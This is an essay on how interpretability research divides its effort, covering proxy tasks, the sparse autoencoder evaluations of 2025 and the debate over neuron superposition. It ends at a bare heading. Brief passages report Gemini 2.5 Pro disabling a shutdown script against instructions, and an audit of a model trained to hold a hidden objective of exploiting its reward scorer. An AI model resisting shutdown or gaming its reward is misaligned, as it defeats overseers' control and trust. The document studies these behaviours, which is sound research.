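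Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, answered that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, so anyone who thinks such work can succeed should generally prefer it. Ngo clarified that he was not saying everyone will die unless somebody understands intelligence from first principles. He thinks engineering may reduce the risk, but that this would take luck, and that engineering can easily do harm too. He considers mechanistic interpretability one of only two areas of AI safety that seem robustly good, and fears that near-term work on it will drift towards producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

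Shah found it odd to combine this view with a less than 50% chance of catastrophe, which is Ngo's estimate. His reason was that success in a complicated situation usually follows an S-shaped curve. A common formula for one is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where x measures how favourable the situation is. If x is 0, the chance is 50%, and improving x by 1 raises it to 73%. If x is −4, the chance is 2%, and the same improvement raises it only to 5%. Someone who thinks the outcome is uncertain should therefore expect many ordinary improvements to help. Shah allowed for exceptions, for example if people have almost no ability to tell which changes are improvements. Ngo's view that engineering work can easily backfire is close to that exception, so the formula doesn't settle their disagreement.

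Even if most progress is incremental, curiosity-driven projects can be worth more on average. Suppose 100 incremental projects are each worth 1, and one in 100 curiosity-driven projects is worth 200 while the rest are worth nothing. Almost every success will be incremental, but the average curiosity-driven project will be worth twice as much. A funder who can afford only five of them has a 5% chance of getting the valuable one, so the whole field can take this risk more easily than any one funder can.

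Newton and Darwin are also weak evidence, because people remember them for having succeeded. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Amer, 2026) adds that they had no deadline. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* about 20 years after he first worked out natural selection, and an interpretability researcher may not have that long.

The DeepMind team agrees with Ngo more than Shah's reply might suggest. It thinks curiosity-driven science may well produce the most important insights and wants part of the field to pursue it, though its members disagree about how large that part should be. Its December 2025 advice was about where the next researcher should go, and it rested on a belief that the field does too much curiosity-driven work because researchers enjoy it. Anthropic's team has since moved towards near-term work as well, which weakens the case for adding the next researcher to that work.

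### A narrow goal with a wide range of methods

It is tempting to treat near-term tasks as exploitation and full understanding as exploration, but the goal and the novelty of the method are separate choices:

| Goal | Using an established method | Trying a newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term safety task | Steer a model to reduce its awareness of tests | Audit a model with natural language autoencoders |
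| Full understanding | Train larger sparse autoencoders | Trace circuits in sparse models, or read neurons directly |

The DeepMind team broadened its methods when it narrowed its goal. Under its old definition, interpretability research had to use a model's internals and aim at understanding, but now either is enough. The new definition includes steering, which can change behaviour without explaining it, and reading a model's written reasoning, which doesn't involve the internals.

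One of the team's own investigations shows the difference. While solving a series of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished, even when the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, so they never needed to examine its activations. A team committed to one interpretability method would probably have spent much longer on this question.

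Teams with near-term goals can also do open-ended work. According to the DeepMind team, Lindsey's group of five at Anthropic usually starts with an interesting question or behaviour and tries many tools until it understands what is happening. The group finds concrete tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful before then. The DeepMind team thinks the group is unusually successful and attributes this partly to its good judgement about what to study, so other teams may not be able to copy its success.

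A funder should therefore record each project's goal and method separately. Otherwise it might move all eight teams to near-term tasks and believe it had diversified, even though every team was using steering and probes.

### How long full understanding would take

The case for full understanding is much weaker if the deadline is close, so it would help to know how fast the work is going. Gao's next milestone is a fully interpretable GPT-1, a 2018 language model with about 117 million weights. A model with a trillion weights is about 8,500 times as large, which takes about 13 doublings to reach. If researchers had already fully interpreted GPT-1 and could double the size of the models they understand every six months, they would need another six and a half years to understand a trillion-weight model.

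| Chance of the deadline each year | Chance of having six and a half years |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 20% | 23% |
| 5% | 72% |

The estimate relies on an invented doubling time. It is optimistic in that researchers have not reached the first milestone and the leading models may keep growing. But it is also pessimistic, because AI could speed up the research and partial understanding might be useful before the work is finished.

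Forecasts of the deadline won't settle this, but a funder can replace the invented number with a measured one. It could set a standard, such as explaining 90% of a model's performance on ordinary text under one of Gao's tests, and record each year the size of the largest model explained to that standard. If that size has not doubled after a year, the work is unlikely to reach the leading models before any of the deadlines in the table, unless it speeds up a great deal.

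### What carries over to later models

Gao and the DeepMind team also disagree about how much the first dangerous systems will differ from current language models. The DeepMind team expects them to be similar if they arrive soon, which makes today's leading models the best ones to study. It holds projects on tiny models to a higher standard because the quirks of tiny models may not appear in larger ones. Gao expects powerful AI to look very different, and therefore expects knowledge of why a method works to stay useful longer than the method itself.

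Researchers can test this before powerful AI arrives. One group could develop a steering or probing method on one generation of models while another develops a mechanistic explanation of the same behaviour. Before the next generation arrives, each group would write down where it expects its method to fail. If the mechanistic group predicts the failures much better, that supports Gao's view. If the steering or probing method keeps working with minor adjustments, or the mechanism is completely different in the new model, the DeepMind team has the better case. One such test would cover only a small step between similar models, so a funder should include at least one model with a different architecture.

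### Which kind of feedback to trust

Both sides want good feedback, and each says the other's is misleading. The DeepMind team thinks that measuring how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activations taught it little about whether the tool was useful. It would rather judge a method on a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real goal. But proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test and miss real deception. Amer's main criticism is that the DeepMind team doesn't explain how researchers would notice when a proxy task has stopped tracking the real goal.

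*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that near-term researchers judge interpretability methods by the same results as methods that only look at a model's outputs, even though interpretability methods take more resources to use. Interpretability work then survives only if it beats those methods, and the work that does may not be the work that produced the most understanding. This describes the incentive fairly, but if a method takes more resources and never does better on any task, researchers need some other evidence that it has produced understanding.

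Feedback on explanations also has a serious weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. With a one in 1,000 risk of a false result at each location, testing 10,000 locations should produce about ten false results.

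In interpretability, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and test it against explicit alternatives. An untrained network is an easy first comparison. For instance, researchers could run Cammarata's audit on one to see how many of its neurons would count as having one main job.

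A funder could compare the two kinds of feedback by ranking about ten methods on a measure such as circuit faithfulness, then having a separate team use each one to look for flaws planted in a set of models. If the methods with the best explanations also find the most flaws, researchers can use explanation quality as a guide when no suitable task exists. The experiment would also check the proxy tasks, as long as the planted flaws differ from the ones used to design those tasks.

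## Why researchers crowd into one approach, and what corrects it

How much another team adds to near-term safety work or to full understanding depends on how many people already work on each. Nobody assigns researchers across interpretability, so the division of effort comes from hundreds of separate choices. The overall division can be poor even if each choice is sensible.

### Nine chemists and two methods

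Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a group of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can analyse X-ray images of it, or they can guess and build physical models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays, and they still haven't found the structure.

Suppose there are nine chemists. X-rays have a 60% chance of being able to reveal the structure, and model building has a 30% chance. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that at most one of the methods works. If each additional chemist halves the gap between a method's current chance of success and its limit, n chemists succeed with probability

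0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ) using X-rays, and 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ) using models

A chemist working alone has a 30% chance of succeeding with X-rays and a 15% chance with models. But a chemist who joins eight others on X-rays adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to the group's chance, and would add 15 points by being the first to build models.

| On X-rays | On models | Chance that the group succeeds | Prize chance of each X-ray chemist | Prize chance of each model builder |
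|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 60% | 6.7% | – |
| 7 | 2 | 82% | 8.5% | 11.3% |
| 6 | 3 | 85% | 9.8% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 86% | 11.6% | 7.0% |

The last two columns come from Kitcher's second story, about chemists who care only about winning a prize. If a method works, everyone using it is equally likely to win. When all nine use X-rays, the first to leave raises their own chance from 6.7% to 15%. Others follow until six remain on X-rays and nobody gains by switching. In Kitcher's formula, the number who stay is close to p₁N/(p₁ + p₂), where N is the number of chemists and p₁ and p₂ are the limits of the two methods. The selfish group comes within a percentage point of the best possible split, much closer than the high-minded group.

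The priority rule, a real custom in science, resembles the prize because it gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains the rule as a way to divide effort among research programmes to society's benefit. A newcomer to a crowded programme has many rivals for the credit, which makes a neglected programme more attractive.

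Strevens finds that giving credit for being first works especially well for problems where a second success adds little to the first, such as finding a molecule's structure. In interpretability, a second success often adds more, because a second detector may catch flaws that the first one misses. Credit for being first would then give researchers too little reason to develop the second detector.

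Kitcher's chemists also recognise a correct answer when they see one, and they roughly know how many colleagues use each method and how likely it is to work. Interpretability researchers have much less of this information. According to the project summary *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Ryan Muldoon and a colleague argue that slightly weakening two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models makes the models behave in qualitatively different ways. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2020) argues that the way news spreads through a scientific community undermines the favourable view of the priority rule. If researchers can't easily tell whether an explanation of a model is right, the credit may go to the laboratory with the largest audience.

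Even researchers competing for a prize can get stuck on one approach. Suppose model building cannot succeed unless at least two people work on it. A chemist who is the only one to switch from X-rays then has no chance of the prize, so all nine chemists stay with X-rays. If two switch together, each has an 11% chance, up from 6.7%. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move several people at once. In interpretability, the head of a company team can do this, and so can a funder who pays for two teams to work on the same neglected approach.

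### How shared results can mislead a group

Researchers also influence one another through their results. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) describes four medical researchers choosing between an established treatment and a new one. They already know how well the old treatment works, and using it teaches them nothing about the new one. Each uses whichever treatment they think is better.

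The new treatment is better, but only C and D believe so, and only they test it. Both get discouraging results. Such a result has a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so each one multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by two-thirds.

| Researcher | Confidence in the new treatment before | After seeing both results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% |
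| B | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 46% |

All four now prefer the old treatment, so nobody will collect the evidence that could correct the mistake. The chance of two such results in a row is 16%. If D had seen only their own result, D's confidence would have fallen to 56%, and D would have run another test.

Zollman then simulated larger groups. In some, the researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results, while in others everyone saw all the results. The rings settled on the better option more often but took much longer. Among all possible networks of up to six researchers, those with fewer connections were generally more reliable.

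Something like this happened in research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly, but the study persuaded most researchers, and work on bacterial causes nearly stopped for two decades. Robin Warren saw the bacterium in 1979, and in 2005 Warren and Barry Marshall received a Nobel Prize for showing that it causes most ulcers.

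### Whether interpretability is that kind of problem

The ring's advantage depends too much on the simulation's settings to show that interpretability researchers should share less. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had compared options that succeed 50% and 50.1% of the time. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. It also shrank as the group grew or as each researcher collected more data per round.

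Limited sharing therefore helps only when a problem is hard because researchers are few, data is scarce and the options are nearly equal. Interpretability meets the first two conditions fairly well. It has several hundred people but far fewer groups that choose their direction independently, and a team may need months to produce one informative comparison.

The third condition is harder to judge because nobody knows how large the gap between the approaches is. We can still express the gaps in the simulations as D, the measure used earlier, which is the gap between two options divided by the typical random variation in one team's results. With 1,000 trials, a success rate typically varies by about 1.6 percentage points, so Zollman's original gap corresponds to a D of 0.06. The ring's advantage is small when D is 0.6 and gone when D is 1.6. If one interpretability approach is better by enough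 to matter within two years, D is probably well above 0.06.

A stronger objection is that limiting sharing slows researchers down. Rosenstock and colleagues found that, with Zollman's original gap, groups of 100 researchers who shared everything reached the right answer 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. Groups connected in a ring were right every time but took 1,977 rounds. Larger gaps need fewer rounds, but a funder with two years and six-month trials has time for only four.

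The simulated researchers also learn nothing about one option by working on the other. But in interpretability, the failure of one direction-based approach is evidence about the others, and restricting communication would keep other researchers from using that evidence.

A group can protect itself with fewer drawbacks by having some people persist with an approach that looks worse. Rosenstock and colleagues re-examined a model in which researchers usually choose the option with the best results so far but sometimes try the other. A ring, where each researcher shares results only with two neighbors, did better than full sharing when researchers tried the other option 5% of the time, but worse when they tried it 35% of the time. Both differences shrank as the options became easier to tell apart.

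*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues more broadly that slow-changing habits, errors in communication and sparse networks may all help a group for the same reason, because they keep it considering several solutions for a while before it agrees on one. A funder can get that benefit directly by paying for exploration, while still letting everyone share what they find.

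### Tools, training and prestige

Interpretability researchers also have their own reasons to crowd into one method, most obviously that shared tools make it much cheaper than the rest. Training Google DeepMind's public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 took more than a fifth as much computing as training GPT-3. Renting that much computing would cost an outsider a few hundred thousand dollars, but anyone can download the autoencoders for free.

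Suppose a grant lasts six months. A researcher using the released autoencoders can start experiments in the first week, while one with an untried method spends three months building tools. The untried method must then produce results twice as fast to keep up. If ten later projects would reuse the new tools, those three months of building would save the field 30 months of work. But the person who builds the tools gets little of that benefit and may have nothing to publish when the grant ends.

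Releasing tools is still good for the field, and withholding them would only slow work on the dominant method. A funder could instead pay for comparable tools for one or two neglected approaches. Anthropic has already provided such tools for one newer method by releasing natural language autoencoders for open models, and researchers may now crowd into that method too.

Training programmes can prolong an imbalance between approaches. Mentors teach the methods they know, and newcomers need a project they can finish in a few months. If 60% of mentors work on one approach and students are divided evenly among mentors, 60% of the next cohort will start on that approach, even if the latest evidence favours another. Nobody seems to have measured how strong this effect is in interpretability. A programme could measure it by recording each student's method on arrival and again a year after they leave.

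Prestige affects which results researchers choose to produce. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao says that researchers who apply a stricter test of an explanation usually get a result that looks no more impressive than older ones, so few want to write that paper. Gao thinks the field should give more credit for rigour. Until it does, a new approach can look worse than an old one just because it was tested more strictly.

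### Two complaints about where the effort went

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the field followed its most prominent people. Commenting on the Google DeepMind team's December 2025 announcement, he said the disappointing outcome of an approach "so dominant for years" was entirely foreseeable, and he blamed a culture of "genius worship". Seven months earlier, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) had argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the attention the work receives should depend on its track record, not mainly on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

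The DeepMind team's complaint, by contrast, is that the field does too much curiosity-driven work because researchers enjoy it.

Hendrycks's argument is weak if "one approach" means one technique. The AI Frontiers essay itself lists several: pictures of what excites a neuron (2015), maps of the parts of an image that influence a decision, searches for the sentences that most excite a language model's neurons, a months-long circuit analysis of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla (2023), and sparse autoencoders. The techniques are more alike in their aim, since most try to explain a model from its small parts upwards.

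Sparse autoencoders dominated for a time, but in Arb's count for the year to November 2025, they accounted for only about a fifth of the papers and a ninth of the staff. The count may have missed the peak, because the DeepMind team had announced in March 2025 that it was making them a lower priority. The evidence fits a surge of a year or two better than a decade of dominance.

There is less evidence that prestige caused the surge. People may have followed Anthropic because of its reputation, or because *Towards Monosemanticity* presented unusually readable features and a method they could copy. One way to tell these explanations apart would be to have reviewers score the same proposals with and without the laboratories' names. If proposals from famous laboratories scored lower without the names, reputation would be affecting reviewers' judgement.

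Hendrycks also has an approach to promote. The essay recommends representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons, and Hendrycks has contributed to that work. The approach is close to steering, and plain steering later did as well as sparse autoencoders in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, which gives Hendrycks some support. But representation engineering also depends on directions, so moving everyone to it would not diversify the field much.

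The DeepMind team's claim is harder to test, because Arb classifies work by agenda, not motive. Pragmatic interpretability, steering, concept monitoring and lie detection together had about a third of the staff. Much of the other work could be driven by curiosity, but researchers may also study steering out of curiosity or trace circuits to solve a safety problem. Even a perfect count of curiosity-driven work wouldn't show whether there is too much of it, because that depends on what the work produces.

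*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* made this complaint before the DeepMind announcement, objecting that most of this research "isn't even aimed at being useful right now".

Both complaints could be true, since Hendrycks and Hiscott also blame taste. They think the wish for a complete, orderly explanation draws in mathematically minded people. If most researchers like the same kind of explanation, following their curiosity will bring them together instead of spreading them out. A funder who wants variety might therefore recruit people from other backgrounds, such as neuroscience or security testing, before telling anyone what to work on.

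### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Cost to a funder with eight teams | Evidence that it works | Cause it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve a team for neglected approaches | An eighth of its capacity | Simulations and studies of funders | Each researcher prefers the likelier method |
| Publish failures | A few weeks per project | Simulations | Teams repeat each other's mistakes |
| Count on laboratories to differ | Almost nothing | Weak | One organisation's judgement spreads to all |
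| Award some grants by lottery | Some loss of reviewers' judgement | Mostly theoretical | Reviewers share the same taste |

Reserved funding has the best support. The exploratory researchers in the simulations behave much as a team with reserved funding would, and the observational comparison of Hughes and NIH biologists also supports it. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that an invisible hand alone does not produce a good division of effort, which also depends on institutions inside and outside science. A funder should still check what other funders are supporting, because two funders who each reserve a team for the same neglected approach may start another crowd. They could check with little effort by exchanging lists of planned grants.

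Publishing a failure takes less time than repeating it. If four teams each spend three months finding that the same idea doesn't work, a report from the first could have saved the others nine months in total. Researchers have little reason to write that report, because it earns almost no credit. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the priority rule, which credits whoever publishes a discovery first, also systematically discourages researchers from repeating earlier work to check it. A funder can counter both problems by paying for the extra weeks this work takes and withholding the last part of a grant until the report is public.

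The ulcer study shows that a published failure can also mislead. If a trial wrongly rejects a good approach 30% of the time, two independent trials will both do so only 9% of the time. A useful report of a failure therefore gives enough detail for others to see what the team didn't try. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest setting standards for how much data a community needs before it confirms or rejects a theory.

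Laboratories can pursue different approaches without new money from an outside funder. One commenter on Gao's essay was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were following complementary approaches, and thought the field would benefit as long as both kept publishing. But the funder has no control over what they study or publish, and in 2024 both companies and Anthropic were training sparse autoencoders. The funder should treat this variety as a bonus that could disappear within a year.

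The philosopher Jamie Shaw has outlined a model in which a lottery determines funding. A common compromise is a partial lottery, in which reviewers reject the clearly weak proposals, accept any exceptional ones and draw lots among the rest. Suppose 20 proposals are good enough, 12 of them use the dominant method, and the funder can afford five. Reviewers who slightly prefer the dominant method could give it all five grants. A lottery would give other approaches two grants on average, with only a 5% chance of giving them none.

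The drawback is that the funder ignores whatever the reviewers know about those 20 proposals. The better reviewers are at picking out the best ones, the greater the loss. A funder could check this by comparing past scores with how the projects turned out. It could also use a weighted lottery, which gives better-rated proposals a higher chance.

A grant lottery can only fund proposals that researchers submit. If five of 20 proposals will be funded and only one uses a different method, that one has a 25% chance of winning a grant. When readily available tools and training have already drawn nearly every applicant to the same method, the funder would do better to spend the money on tools and mentors for a different method.

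## When to drop an approach and when to return to it

Funders who have paid for an approach's tools and mentors will be reluctant to give it up, and so will the researchers who have learned it. Interpretability researchers have recently made two opposite mistakes. Laboratories worked on sparse autoencoders for more than a year before anyone compared them properly with simpler tools. Around 2023, much of the field stopped trying to interpret single neurons, then took about three years to check whether that was still the right choice.

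### Setting the test before the work starts

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team sets out a procedure that begins with the real goal, such as finding out whether a model is secretly working against its developers. Researchers can't measure this on models that don't exist yet, so they choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models. They then ask whether success on the task would convince them that they had made progress towards the goal, and if it wouldn't, they choose a different task.

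A proxy task can also test understanding. A team that thinks it has found the component where a model stores the user's name could predict that the model will be unable to give the name without it, then remove the component to test the prediction.

The new method must then beat a baseline, the simplest existing method that does the same job. The DeepMind team advises spending a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything more elaborate. Another simple option is prefilling, in which researchers write the first words of the model's answer and let the model continue. This turned out to be the best available way to get models to reveal secret knowledge.

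The comparison needs enough test cases. If the new method is right 85% of the time and the baseline 80%, a team needs about 900 cases for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The DeepMind team also sets a time limit in advance. It aims to get good evidence within two weeks of whether a direction is working, and drops the direction if there are no promising results. A project that needs longer can have one extension, with its own limit. The team calls the two-week target ambitious and accepts that some work, such as developing new architectures, needs more time.

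Such a short limit will end some good projects but can still be worthwhile. Suppose one idea in five is good and each idea takes 14 weeks to complete. Within two weeks, half of the good ideas show a signal and a tenth of the bad ones show a false one. A researcher who drops every idea that hasn't shown a signal by then will complete an average of 1.25 good ideas a year, compared with 0.74 for someone who gives every idea the full 14 weeks. The rule stops helping if fewer than about a quarter of good ideas show a signal that early. If only a tenth do, the researcher completes 0.33 good ideas a year. A funder should therefore give a longer first trial to approaches that develop slowly, like the slow starter in the rising bandit example.

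The DeepMind team recommends talking to someone who isn't on the project when the time is up. This works best if the reviewer and the researchers agreed on the task, the baseline and the passing score before the work began. Otherwise the researchers can always find some measure on which their method has improved.

### Optimising the proxy instead of the goal

A team that works on one proxy task for long enough can improve its score without getting closer to the goal. Some of the improvement is due to chance. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a method, each correct 70% of the time, and scores each on a separate set of 200 cases. The best version will score about 76% on average, so it will seem to beat a baseline that is correct 72% of the time, although it is worse. Retesting that version on new cases would reveal this.

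Testing on new cases of the same kind won't help if the task differs from the goal. The lie detector that reacts only to "I should lie now" would pass any number of tests built from similar sentences. The DeepMind team tells researchers to keep asking how their task could diverge from what they care about, and what would happen on different data. An outside reviewer could enforce this with a test that the researchers never see, such as one on a different model that lies for a different reason.

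### Why better reconstruction told researchers little

For much of 2024, researchers compared sparse autoencoders mainly by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of active features. The DeepMind team found several designs that improved these scores. But the team says that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it learned little about whether the method could make any activation readable, which was why it worked on the method.

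One common score was the "loss recovered". A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word, so lower is better. Researchers replace one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, measure the loss, and compare it with the loss when they set the activations to zero:

loss recovered = (L₀ − Lₛ) / (L₀ − L)

L is the model's normal loss, Lₛ is its loss when a layer is replaced with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and L₀ is its loss when that whole layer is set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.3 and 12, the autoencoder recovers 97% of the loss. The score is this close to perfect only because setting the layer to zero raises the loss so much.

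Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed measuring instead how much less compute it would take to train a model that performs as badly as the one with the autoencoder inserted. Inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Leo Gao basically agreed and called the numbers from the zero comparison misleadingly big.

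The example shows how both descriptions can be true. Suppose that training cannot bring the loss below 1.7, and that the part above 1.7 shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.15), where C is the training compute. These figures are close to published estimates. The reconstruction doubles that part, from 0.3 to 0.6, which gives the same loss as a model trained with about 1% of the compute. The autoencoder therefore recovers 97% of the loss, but it also undoes the benefit of about 99% of the training compute.

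Bushnaq's measure is more informative, but it depends on extrapolation. Neel Nanda replied that the right curve is usually hard to find. An auditor also can't tell from either number whether the autoencoder has lost many unimportant details or the one feature that would reveal deception.

### The tests of 2025

Three groups tested sparse autoencoders on practical tasks in early 2025. One of them, a team at DeepMind, published its results in March. The team wanted to detect harmful requests to a chat model, including kinds that were missing from the training data. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle these unfamiliar requests better than an ordinary probe would.

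Instead, an ordinary probe, which used all of a layer's activations, was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe limited to about 20 of the autoencoder's features fitted the training data but did clearly worse on unfamiliar requests. Autoencoders trained on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe that the team trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse. This suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information that the probe needed.

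Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared autoencoder probes with ordinary methods on 113 datasets. They tested conditions where readable features might help: few training examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. For each dataset, they chose the most promising method from a set of ordinary ones, then chose again with autoencoder probes added to the set. Autoencoder probes did best on some datasets, but adding them didn't consistently improve the results. This design would be useful for a funder to copy because it measures what a new method adds to the old ones.

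AxBench, a benchmark from Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, tested steering and detection with 500 concepts. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and a zero on any of these gave a zero overall. Asking the model to include the concept scored about 0.89 on average. Steering with the difference between average activations scored 0.24, and steering with an autoencoder feature scored 0.17.

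Most of the autoencoder's shortfall in the detection results came from choosing the wrong feature. The difference between averages scored about 0.94 and the autoencoder only 0.70, where 1 means that the method always ranks text containing the concept above text without it, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the researchers picked each feature using labeled examples instead of its automatic description, the autoencoder scored 0.92.

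The same may be true of steering. Later in 2025, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov found that steering with existing autoencoders worked two to three times better if they kept only features that strongly affect what the model writes. This made it competitive with methods that need labeled data.

### Where sparse autoencoders helped

All of these tests gave the researchers a concept to look for, but sparse autoencoders have done better when researchers didn't have one. In the audit that Amodei described, published by Samuel Marks and colleagues in March 2025, the planted flaw was a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Three of four teams found the objective, and autoencoders were among the tools that worked. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, didn't find it.

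The DeepMind team admires this work but points out that some of the successful methods amounted to a sophisticated text search, because the auditors could search the training data, which contained a small share of obviously suspicious documents. The training data behind a real flaw might contain no such documents.

Researchers have also used autoencoders to find faults in datasets and to discover that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person or place. The DeepMind team concluded that the method is powerful for discovery. Someone who already knows what they want to study is better off building a dataset about it than using an autoencoder.

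Later commercial experience supports this, with exceptions. In the interview *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of Goodfire discuss why classifiers trained on raw activations sometimes beat autoencoder features at detecting made-up facts, harmful intent and personal information. But one study that the DeepMind team cites found autoencoders better at detecting personal information, except when all the text was in English.

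By 2026 the method also had competition in discovery from natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions an auditor can read directly.

### Whether DeepMind was right to cut back

The DeepMind team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025. It thought their usefulness no longer justified the amount the field was investing in them, though it didn't call them useless.

The three failures were weaker evidence than three independent ones would have been. All three groups relied mainly on Google's Gemma 2 models, and the DeepMind and Kantamneni papers shared some researchers. Suppose a funder begins with even odds that autoencoders are worth using for detection, and each bad result is twice as likely if they aren't. Three independent bad results would lower the chance to 11%. If all three came from a single weakness in the Gemma autoencoders, they would count as one result, and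 the chance would fall only to 33%.

Even at 33%, cutting back on autoencoders was reasonable for a team that mostly needed detection and steering, because probes already worked well and needed far less computation. The case for dropping autoencoders for discovery was weaker, because none of the three groups had tested that use thoroughly. The team kept them as one of its tools, which left room for discovery work.

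The decision could have come sooner. Google released its large public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2 in the summer of 2024, so the team could have compared autoencoders with ordinary probes at least seven months before it published a comparison. If ten people worked on autoencoders during those months, they spent almost six person-years. Two people could probably have run a first comparison in a few weeks.

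### Why the field gave up on single neurons

The main argument for sparse autoencoders was that researchers couldn't interpret the neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a rater scored how well a single explanation fitted each neuron's behaviour, out of 14. The median neuron scored 0 because the rater couldn't think of any explanation to test. The OpenAI project that Cammarata had started did little better that year, finding 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

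If superposition was the cause, studying neurons directly made little sense. A network could overlap its concepts in many almost equally good ways, so the mixture in any one neuron would be arbitrary. Researchers would have to separate the mixtures first, which the autoencoder was meant to do.

Cammarata now argues that the field misread its early evidence, including the car feature that seemed to spread across dog neurons. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of the kind superposition would produce. The neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape they share, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

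He also trained improved versions of the same vision network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition happens when a network runs out of neurons, the smallest versions should combine unrelated concepts. Instead, they represented broader concepts. For example, a small network had a single neuron for many kinds of car where a larger one had several.

Poor tools can also make a neuron's behavior seem less consistent than it is. One neuron in a language model responds to text about the Titanic and, apparently, to unrelated text. Cammarata found that in the unrelated cases, the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool didn't reveal this because it took only the preceding words into account.

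The 1.7% from 2023 and the roughly 90% from Cammarata's preliminary 2026 audit of Qwen3-32B measure different things. The OpenAI project in 2023 had GPT-4 describe each neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and tested how well the description predicted the neuron's activity. Cammarata's audit found that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) had one main job, but a neuron can have one job and still be hard to predict. The model, the tools and the standard had all changed by 2026, so nobody can tell from these two numbers how much of the difference comes from each. Running the 2023 test on Qwen3-32B and the 2026 audit on GPT-2 XL would help separate their effects.

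Cammarata, who presents all this as a working hypothesis, warns against relying on a single score for how clean a network is.

### What critics said

Chris Potts of Stanford University, who worked on AxBench, called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought it gave the public an unrealistic picture, because researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) described the field as split.

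Cammarata accepted that some people had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. This is a large concession because most neurons could be readable even if the computations that matter for safety depend on how hundreds of them combine.

*I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) takes a position in between. Every layer of a language model reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Linsefors expects concepts to overlap there, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in the neurons, because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, sparse autoencoders may still be useful for the residual stream, but researchers who study neurons can do without them.

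In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether it applies to their models. testingthewaters adds that interpretability was supposed to help people anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not cover what the neuron does in those situations.

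### Testing the neurons again

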